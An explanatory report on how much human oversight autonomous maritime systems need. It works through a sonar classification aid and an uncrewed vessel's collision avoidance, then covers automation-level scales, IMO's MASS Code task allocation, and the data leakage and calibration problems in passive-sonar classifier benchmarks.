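# How much human oversight an autonomous system needs, from sonar decision support to supervising uncrewed vessels

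## What perception-to-action loops, autonomy and oversight are

A perception-to-action loop is the repeating cycle in which a person or machine senses its surroundings, interprets the result, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the situation, and the next round of sensing detects the change. A helmsman who glances at the compass, sees that the ship has drifted five degrees to port and turns the wheel has completed one loop. An autopilot does the same many times a minute. Machines now run such loops in cars, aircraft and ships, and anyone who builds or approves such a machine must decide how much of the loop a person should carry out, approve, watch or be able to stop.

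Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, usually divide the loop into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed this division in 2000. It is useful because a machine can take over any one stage and leave the rest to a person. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, uses the same four stages to define a "control action" in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026).

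### Two loops at sea

The first example is a sonar aid that helps an operator work out what kind of ship is nearby. In the first stage, passive sonar uses hydrophones (underwater microphones) to pick up the noise of a ship's engine and propeller, without sending out any sound itself. In the second, a computer filters the signal, works out how its energy spreads over frequency and time, and compares the pattern with recordings of known ships. It might rank "cargo ship" first and "tanker" a distant second. The operator looks at the display, and may also listen to the sound or remember that a ferry crosses here at this hour, then decides whether to accept the label, reject it or wait for more noise. Acting here means reporting the contact (sonar operators' word for a detected object) to whoever commands the ship. This is decision support, in which the machine senses, interprets or recommends,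 and a person decides and acts.

For example, an uncrewed cargo vessel might be heading north at ten knots when its radar and cameras detect a ship off the starboard bow, heading west at the same speed. Each ship is four nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so the software predicts that both will get there in 24 minutes. The international collision regulations require a power-driven vessel to keep out of the way of another crossing from its starboard side, so the uncrewed vessel must give way. The software checks possible turns against nearby traffic and shallow water, because IMO expects that an avoiding action will not create another intolerable risk. It selects a turn to starboard that passes behind the other ship, and moves the rudder. The loop then repeats with new radar returns, which show whether the gap is opening.

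In supervisory control, the machine runs the perception-to-action loop, and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. That person may work in a remote operations centre, a place away from the vessel from which people can operate some or all of its functions, and may follow the vessel on a screen without touching the controls. This arrangement suits work at a distance because the quick rudder corrections happen on board. A lag on the satellite link delays the supervisor's instructions but does not make the steering unstable.

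### Autonomy and oversight

Autonomy is the ability of a system to determine its own actions, under stated conditions, without a person intervening. The same vessel may therefore be autonomous in open water and moderate seas but not at a harbour entrance. IMO also reserves the word "autonomous" for equipment that engineers have designed and verified for the stated conditions, so coping with them in practice is not enough.

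Frizell and Weir (2024) use a stricter definition in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. Writing about warships, they call a machine autonomous only if it adapts to changes around it, draws on past experience and performs a complete task. An autopilot that holds a heading would count only as automation under this definition, because holding a heading is just one part of navigating. The stricter definition is useful because it draws attention to what the machine leaves undone. It is also hard to apply, and Frizell and Weir concede that where a complete task begins and ends is somewhat subjective.

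Human oversight is a person's ability to understand what a system is doing, check its decisions, and intervene or override in time. A supervisor who understands the crossing situation only after 23 of the 24 minutes has nominal oversight but too little time to act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that this requires an overseer who understands enough to recognise when to act and has enough control to carry out the action. Someone who is responsible for oversight but lacks the means to exercise it provides only an illusion of control.

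The same authors list three ways in which oversight can work, each more demanding than the one before. In the first, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits, which is the vessel supervisor's main job. In the second, a person catches the machine's errors, which is the sonar operator's main job. In the third, a person relies on the machine when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, consistently enough that the pair outperforms either alone. This last result is not a safe assumption. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, the kind a sonar operator performs.

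### Consent and veto

A machine in consent mode acts only after a person approves, while a machine in veto mode acts unless a person stops it within a set time. For the crossing ship, software in consent mode proposes the turn and waits for approval. In veto mode, it displays the turn, counts down from, say, sixty seconds, and then moves the rudder unless someone stops it.

Consent mode and veto mode lead to the same turn when an attentive supervisor agrees with it. They differ when nobody answers, because the supervisor is busy with another vessel or the link has dropped. The vessel then holds its course towards the crossing point in consent mode, but turns in veto mode. Consent is the more cautious choice for many actions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure such as power and transport, reserves high-consequence decisions for a person, who takes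 control before the system acts. Waiting for a person protects people only where the delay is safe. A sonar report can usually wait for an operator's approval, but a vessel on a collision course cannot wait for long.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the approval requirement as a gate, which blocks an action until somebody opens it, and the veto window as a switch, which lets a process run until somebody turns it off. They object to older numbered scales of automation, which put the two modes on adjacent levels as if they differed only in degree, and argue that the person's causal role differs in kind. The unanswered prompt supports their argument, because the action is blocked under an approval requirement but goes ahead under a veto window.

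A gate can still be a poor check. Baum and Laux count even a routine sign-off as a gate, however little attention the person pays, because the process stops without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. After enough prompts, users stop looking closely at what they approve. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), effective assessment requires judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. A sonar operator who sees only the words "cargo ship" has no independent basis for disagreeing, but one who also has the sound and the frequency display can check the label before approving it.

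### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and journalists often use three phrases to describe a person's role in an automated process. The person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce its result without them, as in consent mode. They are "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but they can step in, as in veto mode. They are "out of the loop" if they have no part in normal running, although designers may have set safety limits beforehand.

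The phrases don't specify which stage the human is involved in. The sonar operator is in the loop for reporting, since no report goes out without the operator's decision, but is out of the loop while the software filters the signal. If the filter discards a faint contact, the operator never gets to decide about it, and the label "human in the loop" doesn't show this.

One person can oversee the uncrewed vessel in several ways during a single voyage. IMO expects the master to approve the voyage plan before the navigation system can use it, which puts the master in the loop for planning. For the turn away from the crossing ship, the master may only be on the loop, able to override the system. If a small boat appears from behind a headland at close range, the software may have to swerve before anyone ashore can react. Baum and Laux give the similar example of emergency braking in a car, which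 happens too fast for a person to correct, though the person can adjust the settings in advance. For the vessel, such a setting might be the minimum passing distance from other craft.

Part of the confusion comes from the history of the phrase "human in the loop", which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents accidents; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises the use of force; and in machine learning, the person's corrections help to train the model. Those corrections may improve a later classifier without fixing the current wrong label. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the phrase to people's involvement in requirements, design, deployment and governance.

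Wilson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "loop". Keeping a friend in the loop means passing on news without expecting the friend to act, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machinery. A supervisor who receives every radar picture but has no working rudder command is in the loop only in the first sense. They accept the metaphor for remotely controlled machines, where information comes back from sensors and commands go out to motors, but reject it for systems that classify or recommend. By that standard, the metaphor fits the uncrewed vessel but is misleading for the sonar aid. Their term "humanwashing" means using such phrases to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. A description can avoid this by naming the stage, saying who performs it, and stating what happens if the person does nothing.

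### More autonomy, less to do, harder work

Autonomy and oversight can vary independently, so more of one does not have to mean less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has criticised single-scale thinking for this reason and prefers to plot automation and human control on separate axes. A simple yacht autopilot can only hold a heading, so a sensible skipper watches it the whole time in a crowded channel. A capable underwater vehicle surveying the seabed may steer around obstacles for hours while nobody watches, because radio barely penetrates seawater and underwater sound carries little data. People still set its mission limits before launch and read its logs afterwards. Autonomy and oversight can also both be high, as on a vessel with excellent navigation software and a dedicated supervisor, or both low, as with a float-switch bilge pump.

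So a system's autonomy does not show how closely anyone oversees it, but it does affect what overseeing is like. The central problem is that more autonomy leaves the person less to do but often makes the remaining task harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of it among users of AI agents. The machine handles the routine cases and leaves the person with those it could not handle. These tend to be complicated and to arrive suddenly, when the person has not been following events closely and may be out of practice. Sonar operators face a milder version of this problem. If the aid labels loud, familiar ships well, the operator is left with the faint, unfamiliar contacts on which its advice is weakest.

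Frizell and Weir consider a warship that has just taken battle damage. An operator must take over a task that the automation normally performs, at short notice and perhaps as a secondary duty. An automatic recovery system helps if it works, but if it fails, the operator takes over even later, with more damage to deal with and even less idea of how it happened. Frizell and Weir conclude that designers should, where possible, avoid leaving a machine in control with a person on standby. They explain well how takeover can fail, but they reason from known human weaknesses and from driverless cars, and report no trials with ships' crews that would show how often it fails.

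IMO, whose code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, takes nearly the opposite position. It says the responsible crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, with ample time and sufficient information to do so. The disagreement is largely about whether they would have enough time. They can have it when a handover is planned an hour before the vessel reaches port, but probably not when radar fails in fog.

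Five factors do most to set how much oversight a particular stage needs:

- **Machine reliability:** the more often the machine errs in the conditions where it will actually work, the more there is for a person to catch.
- **Cost and reversibility of error:** an operator can correct a wrong sonar label a minute later but nobody can undo a collision, and, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, requiring approval for an action does not make the action any easier to reverse.
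- **Time available:** a supervisor can approve a turn with 24 minutes in hand, but for a swerve that must begin within two seconds a person can only set the rules beforehand.
- **Communications:** where the link is slow or likely to fail, live supervision cannot be the main safeguard, and people have to do more of their checking before departure.
- **Novelty of conditions:** the less the present situation resembles those in which engineers tested the machine, the less its past record is worth and the more closely someone should watch it.

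## Describing who does what at each stage

Before anyone can decide how closely a person should oversee a machine, someone has to write down how the two divide the work. Engineers have mostly tried to do this by assigning the division a number on a scale. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, a ship automation researcher, mentions a survey of fourteen such scales in his paper for Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). Their designers had different jobs in mind, which explains much of what each scale gets wrong.

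### Ten levels of authority

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Computers of the period could run a short taught sequence, such as unscrewing a nut from a bolt, before returning the arm to the operator. It therefore made sense to rate how much of one such job the computer took over, which the scale does in ten levels. The right-hand column applies these levels to the uncrewed vessel's turn for the crossing ship.

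| Level | Division of work | The turn to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over to be carried out | The supervisor plans the turn and the autopilot steers it |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The screen shows four possible turns |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one | The screen highlights one of the four |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The screen shows one turn, and the supervisor steers it or does not |
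| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The rudder moves after the supervisor accepts |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time | The rudder moves when the countdown ends |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The vessel turns and the supervisor gets a message |
| 8 | The computer reports only on request | The supervisor has to look up the turn |
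| 9 | The computer decides what to report | The software sends messages about some turns only |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell anyone | The software may turn or hold course without a word to anybody |

Level five is consent mode and level six is veto mode. Through level six, the scale measures authority over a single decision. From level seven onwards, the person can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in how much the system reports to the person about it.

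The sonar aid fits the scale badly. It scores three because it ranks the possible ships, which is fair for the choice of label, but its filter can discard a contact without anyone's approval or knowledge and so belongs near the top. A household thermostat belongs there too. Rødseth uses it to show that a device can be fully autonomous, in the sense of needing nobody, while doing something very simple. The thermostat would rank above a vessel that can navigate a busy strait but gives its supervisor a minute to object. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

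### A level for each stage

Sheridan also co-wrote the main revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which gives each of the four stages its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system then has a profile of four levels instead of a single score. The sonar aid is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, slightly automated in deciding and manual in acting, while the vessel in veto mode is highly automated in all four. The sonar profile shows that software does the filtering, which the single rating of "three" concealed.

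Designers can also use the model to choose how much to automate at each stage. They first assess how a proposed design would affect the operator's mental workload, complacency, skills and situation awareness (perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next). They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order reflects the argument of Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Later experimenters combined the stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises when more stages are automated or the machine has more authority at one of them.

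Some machines cannot be given a profile. If engineers train a neural network to turn camera images directly into rudder commands, nobody can grade analysis and decision separately, because there is no clear point where one stops and the other begins. A profile also leaves out the supervisor's circumstances. Two vessels could have identical profiles even if one has its own supervisor and the other shares one with five more vessels.

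Rødseth objects instead to describing work as a pipeline from sensing to action. As automation increases, the person is left with fewer stages, closer to the end of the pipeline, where they see the software's conclusions but little of the sea. He suggests thinking in layers, with software making detailed corrections at the bottom and a person supervising the higher layers while still seeing the sensor picture. This might keep people better informed, but he did not test it.

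### The IMO's four degrees

IMO needed a scale for legal work. Its Maritime Safety Committee decided in 2017 to investigate which of its rules would have to change for ships that can run without human control. The results, which it published in 2021 as circular MSC.1/Circ.1638, use four degrees of autonomy:

- **Degree one:** the ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate it, and though some operations may run unsupervised at times, the crew stand ready to take control.
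- **Degree two:** people control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- **Degree three:** people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Degrees one to three mostly describe where the people are, while degree four describes what the machine may do. The uncrewed cargo vessel has nobody on board and a supervisor ashore, which suggests degree three, but its software selects the turn and moves the rudder, which suggests degree four. Conversely, a crewed ship whose software avoids traffic for hours while the officers do paperwork can still be degree one, the same as a ship whose computer only recommends a speed.

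In 2018, Rødseth was already citing the preliminary version of these degrees as an example of ambiguity. Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem point out in a companion paper, *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships*, that neither "autonomous" nor "unmanned" implies the other. "Unmanned" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a bridge that stands empty on calm nights while qualified officers sleep below, or a ship that has nobody qualified to operate it but may still carry other people.

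IMO cautioned that its degrees of autonomy are not a hierarchy and that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a voyage. The degrees were reasonable for sorting through treaties, since whether a rule about manning or lifeboats causes difficulty often depends on whether anybody is on board. But using them to describe how much authority a machine has creates problems.

### The case against a single number

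For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" funded by the Department of Defense. It concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" to designers, and in some ways counterproductive. Levels draw attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. They also suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that designers can build a vehicle to run at one level for a whole mission.

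A single rating can't describe the cargo vessel's whole voyage if the level of oversight changes along the way. The vessel might cross open water in veto mode, need approval for each manoeuvre near the coast, and have a person steer it into its berth by remote control. Rating the voyage "level five" would be accurate only for the part near the coast.

Instead of levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board wants designers to state which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer. The division may change with the phase of the mission and the echelon (layer of command), and the board wants designers to make the trade-offs visible. Its panel had reviewed many programmes, so its judgement is good evidence that levels had disappointed the people using them, but weaker evidence of how much better the replacement would work.

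The board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), an essay whose first two myths are that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. The word covers both self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness, the freedom to do it without permission. A vessel with excellent collision avoidance that must wait for approval has the ability but not the freedom. A vessel that may swerve without approval, but whose cameras are useless in fog, is far more dangerous, yet a scale that averages ability and freedom could give both vessels the same middling score.

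Scales that put "fully autonomous" at the top also encourage the belief that full autonomy is always desirable, which Bradshaw and colleagues count among their myths.

### Rating automation and supervision separately

Rødseth proposes describing a ship by the complexity of its operation, how much its automation can do without a person at the controls, and where the available people are. Complexity includes traffic, weather, geography and the condition of the ship. The IMO degrees mix the other two factors together, while Rødseth separates them.

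His "degree of automation" scale runs from DA0 to DA4, and its steps depend only on whether someone has to be at the controls. The experimenters who count stages and authority together use the term more broadly.

At DA0, an operator must be present all the time, as on most ships today. At DA1, the software handles a particular operation, such as berthing or crossing a fjord, and the operator judges how long it is safe to step away. DA2 software can do more, but nobody has defined its limits, so the operator still has to guess how long it is safe to leave. At DA3, called constrained autonomy, engineers have programmed the limits into the system, so it can detect when it is about to exceed them and alert the operator in time. DA4 software can handle everything in the ship's intended conditions without an operator.

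He advises builders to avoid DA2 in most cases. The operator may have to step in at short notice, just as at DA1, so the extra automation saves little on crew.

He describes people's roles with a two-part code, L for local (on board) and R for remote. Each letter gets a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for someone on call, 2 for someone at the control station but not steering, and 3 for someone actively in control. A star marks whoever is in charge. The table gives some of his examples, with the nearest IMO degree added for comparison.

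| People | Automation | Arrangement | Nearest IMO degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3*R0 | DA0 | Ordinary ship's bridge | One |
| L1*R0 | DA3 | Bridge empty for periods, crew on call | One |
| L1R2* | DA3 | Bridge empty, supervisor ashore, crew on call | Two |
| L0R2* | DA3 | Nobody on board, supervisor ashore | Three or four |
| L0R3* | DA0 or DA1 | Nobody on board, full remote control | Three |
| L0R0 | DA4 | Nobody on board or ashore | Four |

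The three DA3 ships have equally capable automation, yet their IMO degrees range from one to four. The two codes together can also reveal a mismatch between a vessel's automation and its operator's availability. For example, DA1 with L0R1* would describe a vessel that needs an attentive operator but has only someone on call.

They are less helpful on consent and veto, because how long an operator can be away from the controls does not determine what the machine may do in the meantime. Rødseth maps both DA1 and DA2 to level five of the older scale, where a person must approve each action. But in an automatic fjord crossing, one of his examples of DA1, no one approves each correction.

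### What levels are still good for

Numbered levels are still used, and habit is only part of the reason. Rødseth doubts that one scale could serve every purpose, but he thinks different scales remain useful for studying workload, analysing risk and giving an industry a shared vocabulary. He offers his factors to explain what the levels mean in practice.

Agreed classes of autonomy are also useful for testing, because without them each approval has to start from scratch. Rødseth and colleagues argue that technical standards need formal definitions of what is being tested, and that regulators will probably want more rigorous tests at some levels of autonomy than at others.

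Cars offer the most successful example. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE, defines six levels of driving automation, from zero to five. Each level is shorthand for a row in a table, which shows who steers, who watches for and responds to events, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works everywhere or only in limited conditions. Six rows cover most of what buyers and regulators need because a car usually has a person in it, trips are short, and there is normally no control centre. Ships have more combinations because the people may be on the bridge, asleep in a cabin, ashore, or watching several vessels at once.

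A level number may be most useful in procurement. A port authority buying a patrol boat can write into its tender that collision avoidance must work at level six, in daylight and in waves of up to a metre, and can reject a bid that offers only advice on a screen. The Defense Science Board intended its framework partly for programme managers and acquisition officers, so both camps accept that buyers need common terms, though they disagree about how much a number can usefully describe. A number works tolerably well for one function in stated conditions, but if the tender demands "a level six boat", two bidders can agree to that and deliver quite different things.

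### How the MASS Code describes a function

Under IMO's MASS Code, shipowners describe each function that is autonomous or remotely operated, rather than giving the whole ship a single autonomy number. The record that accompanies a ship's safety certificate has no box for a degree or level of autonomy.

An "agent" is a human or a piece of software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. A "control action" can be any one of the four stages by itself, so software that only gathers radar returns is performing one, even if a person handles every later stage. Because software can be an agent, one program can supervise another, and a reader who sees a function described as supervised still has to check whether the supervisor is a person.

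A "mode of operation" is the condition under which a ship's functions run: autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. For each mode, IMO expects the description to identify:

- which functions are autonomous and which are under remote operation;
- which agent, human or software, performs each of them;
- how agents supervise the function, and which agents do so;
- whether the agents are on board or somewhere else;
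- which other systems and personnel take part.

The mode can change during a voyage, in which case the owner has to set out the criteria and procedure for switching. The mode can also differ between parts of the same job. IMO divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following and monitoring the route. A person could plan the voyage ashore while software on the ship handles the other three.

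Separately, the owner submits a task allocation summary covering normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It must be detailed enough for an assessor to judge the operators' likely workload and what support they have for thinking through a problem. For example, if one remote operator is responsible for both collision and engine alarms, the assessor can ask what happens when they sound together. The summary also informs decisions about crew numbers and training.

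This is a clear improvement on the four degrees, but the standard form is incomplete. It has a line for each function in each mode, with columns for who performs it, who supervises it and where they are. It has no lines for the separate stages and no column for consent or veto. A vessel that waits for approval before turning and one that turns after sixty seconds unless vetoed could have identical entries, with "software, on board" as performer and "remote operator, ashore" as supervisor. The difference would appear only if the writers of the task allocation summary included it there.

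### Two worked allocations

Giving each stage its own row and adding a column fills both gaps. In the tables below, "neither" means there is no approval step and no set time for a veto. The first table covers the sonar aid.

| Stage | Who acts | Who supervises | Consent or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Hydrophones and recording software, on board | Sonar operator, on board | Neither: recording is continuous |
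| Analyse | Software filters the noise and ranks the possible ships | Sonar operator, but only for contacts that survive the filter | Neither |
| Decide | Sonar operator accepts the label, rejects it or waits | Officer in command | Consent: the label is only a suggestion until the operator accepts it |
| Act | Sonar operator reports the contact | Officer in command | Neither: a person is acting |

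The weakness is in the second row, where the operator cannot supervise what the filter removes. A designer who sees this might let the operator listen to the unfiltered sound, or keep a list of discarded contacts for someone to sample later.

For the vessel, we assume open water, a working link and a remote operator on watch. The other ship is still 24 minutes from the crossing point.

| Stage | Who acts | Who supervises | Consent or veto |
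|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Radar, cameras and tracking software, on board | Remote operator, ashore, who sees the radar and camera pictures | Neither: tracking is continuous |
| Analyse | Software on board predicts the meeting and works out which ship must give way | Remote operator, who can compare the prediction with the radar picture | Neither: a wrong prediction stands unless the operator corrects it |
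| Decide | Software on board selects a turn to starboard | Remote operator | Veto: sixty seconds to stop the turn |
| Act | Software on board moves the rudder | Remote operator, who watches whether the gap opens | Neither: the countdown has ended, but the operator can still override |

In IMO's terms, the top two rows belong largely to the situational awareness sub-function and the bottom two to collision avoidance. Keeping the two together is useful because a veto over the turn is not much use to an operator who cannot tell that the tracking software has missed a fishing boat.

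The table describes only one mode. Near the coast, the owner might change the third row to consent. If the link fails in open water, the software's entries may stay the same, but every entry in the supervision column becomes "nobody". The sixty-second veto period is then only a delay, because no one can use the veto.

This precision makes the table long. Four navigation sub-functions with four stages each take 16 rows. Covering three parts of a voyage, each in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, brings the total to 144, not counting engines or cargo. Most of those rows will repeat one another. An assessor with limited time should start with the rows where a cell changes from one mode to the next, because someone's job changes at that point and they have to notice.

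## Measuring how well a machine classifies passive sonar

The sonar aid's software ranks the possible ships, and an operator decides whether to accept its first choice. How closely the operator needs to check depends on how often that choice is wrong for ships that were not in the training recordings. Published figures are a poor guide to this error rate. On one public collection of recordings, researchers have reported accuracies from 35% to 97%, and most of the difference comes from how they divided the recordings between training and testing.

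### From propeller noise to class probabilities

A hydrophone turns pressure changes in the water into a voltage, which a computer measures thousands of times a second. Much of the sound a hydrophone picks up from a ship comes from rotating parts. A propeller shaft turning 100 times a minute produces a tone at 1.67 hertz (cycles per second), and a four-bladed propeller adds another at four times that rate, about 6.7 hertz. Engines, pumps and generators produce their own tones, mostly below 2,000 hertz. The propeller also makes a hiss across a wide range of frequencies, partly from bubbles that form and collapse around it. This hiss grows louder and quieter as each blade passes.

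These patterns are hard to see in the raw signal, so the computer converts it into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing energy. It cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, calculates how much energy each contains at each frequency, and lines up the results in order. A steady engine tone appears as a straight line. Longer windows separate closer tones but smear brief sounds. A 16-millisecond window cannot separate tones less than about 63 hertz apart, while a one-second window can separate tones one hertz apart.

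Sonar analysts also use two specialised pictures. LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording) brings out the tones by removing the background hiss. DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise) measures how fast the hiss swells and fades, which is another way to find the shaft and blade rates.

Most recent classifiers treat the spectrogram as an image. A neural network passes a clip of a few seconds through layers of filters. The early layers respond to small patterns, such as a piece of a line, and the later ones to combinations of them. The last layer gives each class a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

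p(class) = exp(z for that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Scores of 3 for cargo ship, 1 for tanker and 0 for tug become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. During training, software compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network so that the correct class scores higher next time. The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the sound, so the network would still divide them among cargo ship, tanker and tug if it were given a recording of a whale.

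### Why the sea makes it hard

Wind, waves and other ships cover a ship's faint tones, and its motion shifts their frequency. High frequencies also fade faster than low ones on the way to the hydrophone. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) describes a network trained to tune its own 96 frequency filters. For ships within two kilometres, roughly the lowest 60 filters helped to tell tugs from background noise. When the recordings included ships up to four kilometres away, only about the lowest ten did so reliably.

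Sound also arrives by several paths, directly and after bouncing off the surface or the seabed. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) simulates an echo that arrives four milliseconds after the direct sound, at 60% of its strength. The echo and the direct sound reinforce each other at multiples of 250 hertz and partly cancel halfway between those frequencies. Two tones that leave the ship equally strong can therefore differ fourfold in amplitude at the hydrophone, and the pattern changes as the ship moves.

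Labels are scarce too. Researchers usually take them from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio signal ships use to broadcast their identity, type and position. If only one broadcasting ship is within, say, two kilometres of the hydrophone, they label the recording with that ship's type. This method works near busy ports but cannot label ships that don't broadcast. Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* that hydrophone networks collect years of unlabelled sound, while the labelled collections cover small regions of the ocean.

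In service, there may be no correct answer to compare with the machine's classification. If a contact fades and the operator never learns what it was, any error goes uncounted. Even when the ship is known, a field recording mixes its sound with the effects of the water, and *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it difficult to trace a mistake to either one.

### Keeping each ship on one side of the test

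A fair test uses recordings that played no part in training. Shuffling all the clips and setting some aside, the usual method, causes what specialists call data leakage when applied to ship noise, because neighbouring clips are nearly identical. A ferry that takes ten minutes to pass yields 120 five-second clips, and a random shuffle might put 96 of them in training and 24 in the test. The network can then score well by recognising that ferry on that afternoon, without having learned what ferries have in common.

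*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) presents a large public collection of recordings designed to measure and avoid the problem. It holds 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships and 977 hours of background noise. Two hydrophones made the recordings about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, near Vancouver, between 2016 and 2023. Each ship, identified by its AIS number, appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, as does each day's background noise. The main experiments use equal amounts of data from five classes (cargo ship, tanker, tug, passenger ship and background), totalling 213 hours of sound and 3,175 ships.

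Hashemi and colleagues then trained one network, an image-recognition model called Swin, with and without leakage. They did the same on two older collections from the same waters, DeepShip and VTUAD. These are the accuracies with the better of two kinds of spectrogram:

| Collection | Ships shared between training and test | Ships kept apart | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniqueShip, five classes | 82.6% | 66.5% | 16.1 points |
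| DeepShip, four classes | 71.0% | 58.8% | 12.2 points |
| VTUAD, five classes | 88.8% | 41.6% | 47.2 points |

Across both kinds of spectrogram, random splits inflate accuracy on the two older collections by 10 to 48 percentage points. The best five-class result without leakage is 66.5%. Guessing would score 20%, so the network has learned something about ship types. But an operator who had read that accuracy was 82.6% would expect about one label in six to be wrong, when with new ships it would be about one in three.

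Leakage may not fully explain the sharp drop in performance on VTUAD. The version used in this test includes only five tankers and nine passenger ships, so holding some out for testing leaves few to train on.

Hummel and colleagues help explain why leakage is so strong. They took networks that others had trained on speech, birdsong and general audio, and examined which ship clips the networks represented as similar. For the network that later classified DeepShip best, groups of similar clips matched the recording they came from much better than the type of ship (0.62 against 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1). A simple classifier built on the same representation still reached 65.4% on recordings made later than its training data. The representation therefore contains information about ship type, but the characteristics of each recording largely mask it.

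Older results need to be reassessed according to how the recordings were divided between training and testing, but most earlier studies did not disclose this, according to *DEMONet* (2024). Elsborg and colleagues report 96.63% on VTUAD, but the dataset's published split appears to assign one-second clips at random, so the figure does not measure how well their model would classify new ships. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a published 95.13% on DeepShip while keeping all the clips from each recording in the same set. They got 62.13%, even though the network labelled 99.47% of its training clips correctly. They could not identify a single cause for the gap because the original publication left out too many details.

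Putting each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set is still not strict enough, because one ship can appear in several recordings. With this kind of split, Soti and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 score (which balances missed members of a class against wrong inclusions) of 0.72 on DeepShip. Hashemi and colleagues count such a split as leaky, and their own network's score fell from 0.70 to 0.56 when no ship appeared in both sets.

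Most of these figures are for single clips, so they may understate how well the classifiers would do in practice, when an operator usually has longer to listen. In a separate experiment on DeepShip, Soti and colleagues raised the average F1 score from 0.62 to 0.70 by combining all the clips from each recording.

More data helps most when it comes from more ships. With recording time fixed, Hashemi and colleagues gained 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points each time they doubled the number of ships. With the number of ships fixed, doubling the recording time gained only 0.8 to 1.3. If the gains from adding ships continued at the same rate, going from 66.5% to 80% would take more than five doublings, or roughly forty times as many ships. Using a bigger network didn't help Soti and colleagues, who found that one about 71 times larger than their own did slightly worse. For now, designers should plan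 for an operator who has to catch many wrong labels.

### Calibration

A classifier that is right two times in three is much more useful if its confidence shows which of its labels are likely to be right. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

To check this, testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

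ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. Suppose the aid labels 100 contacts at about 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then labels another 100 at about 60% and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 12.5 points. For risk-averse uses, the same introduction suggests also looking at the largest gap, since an average can hide it. In this example, the largest gap is in the 90% labels, which an operator would be most inclined to accept. The Brier score combines accuracy with calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) explains that it penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

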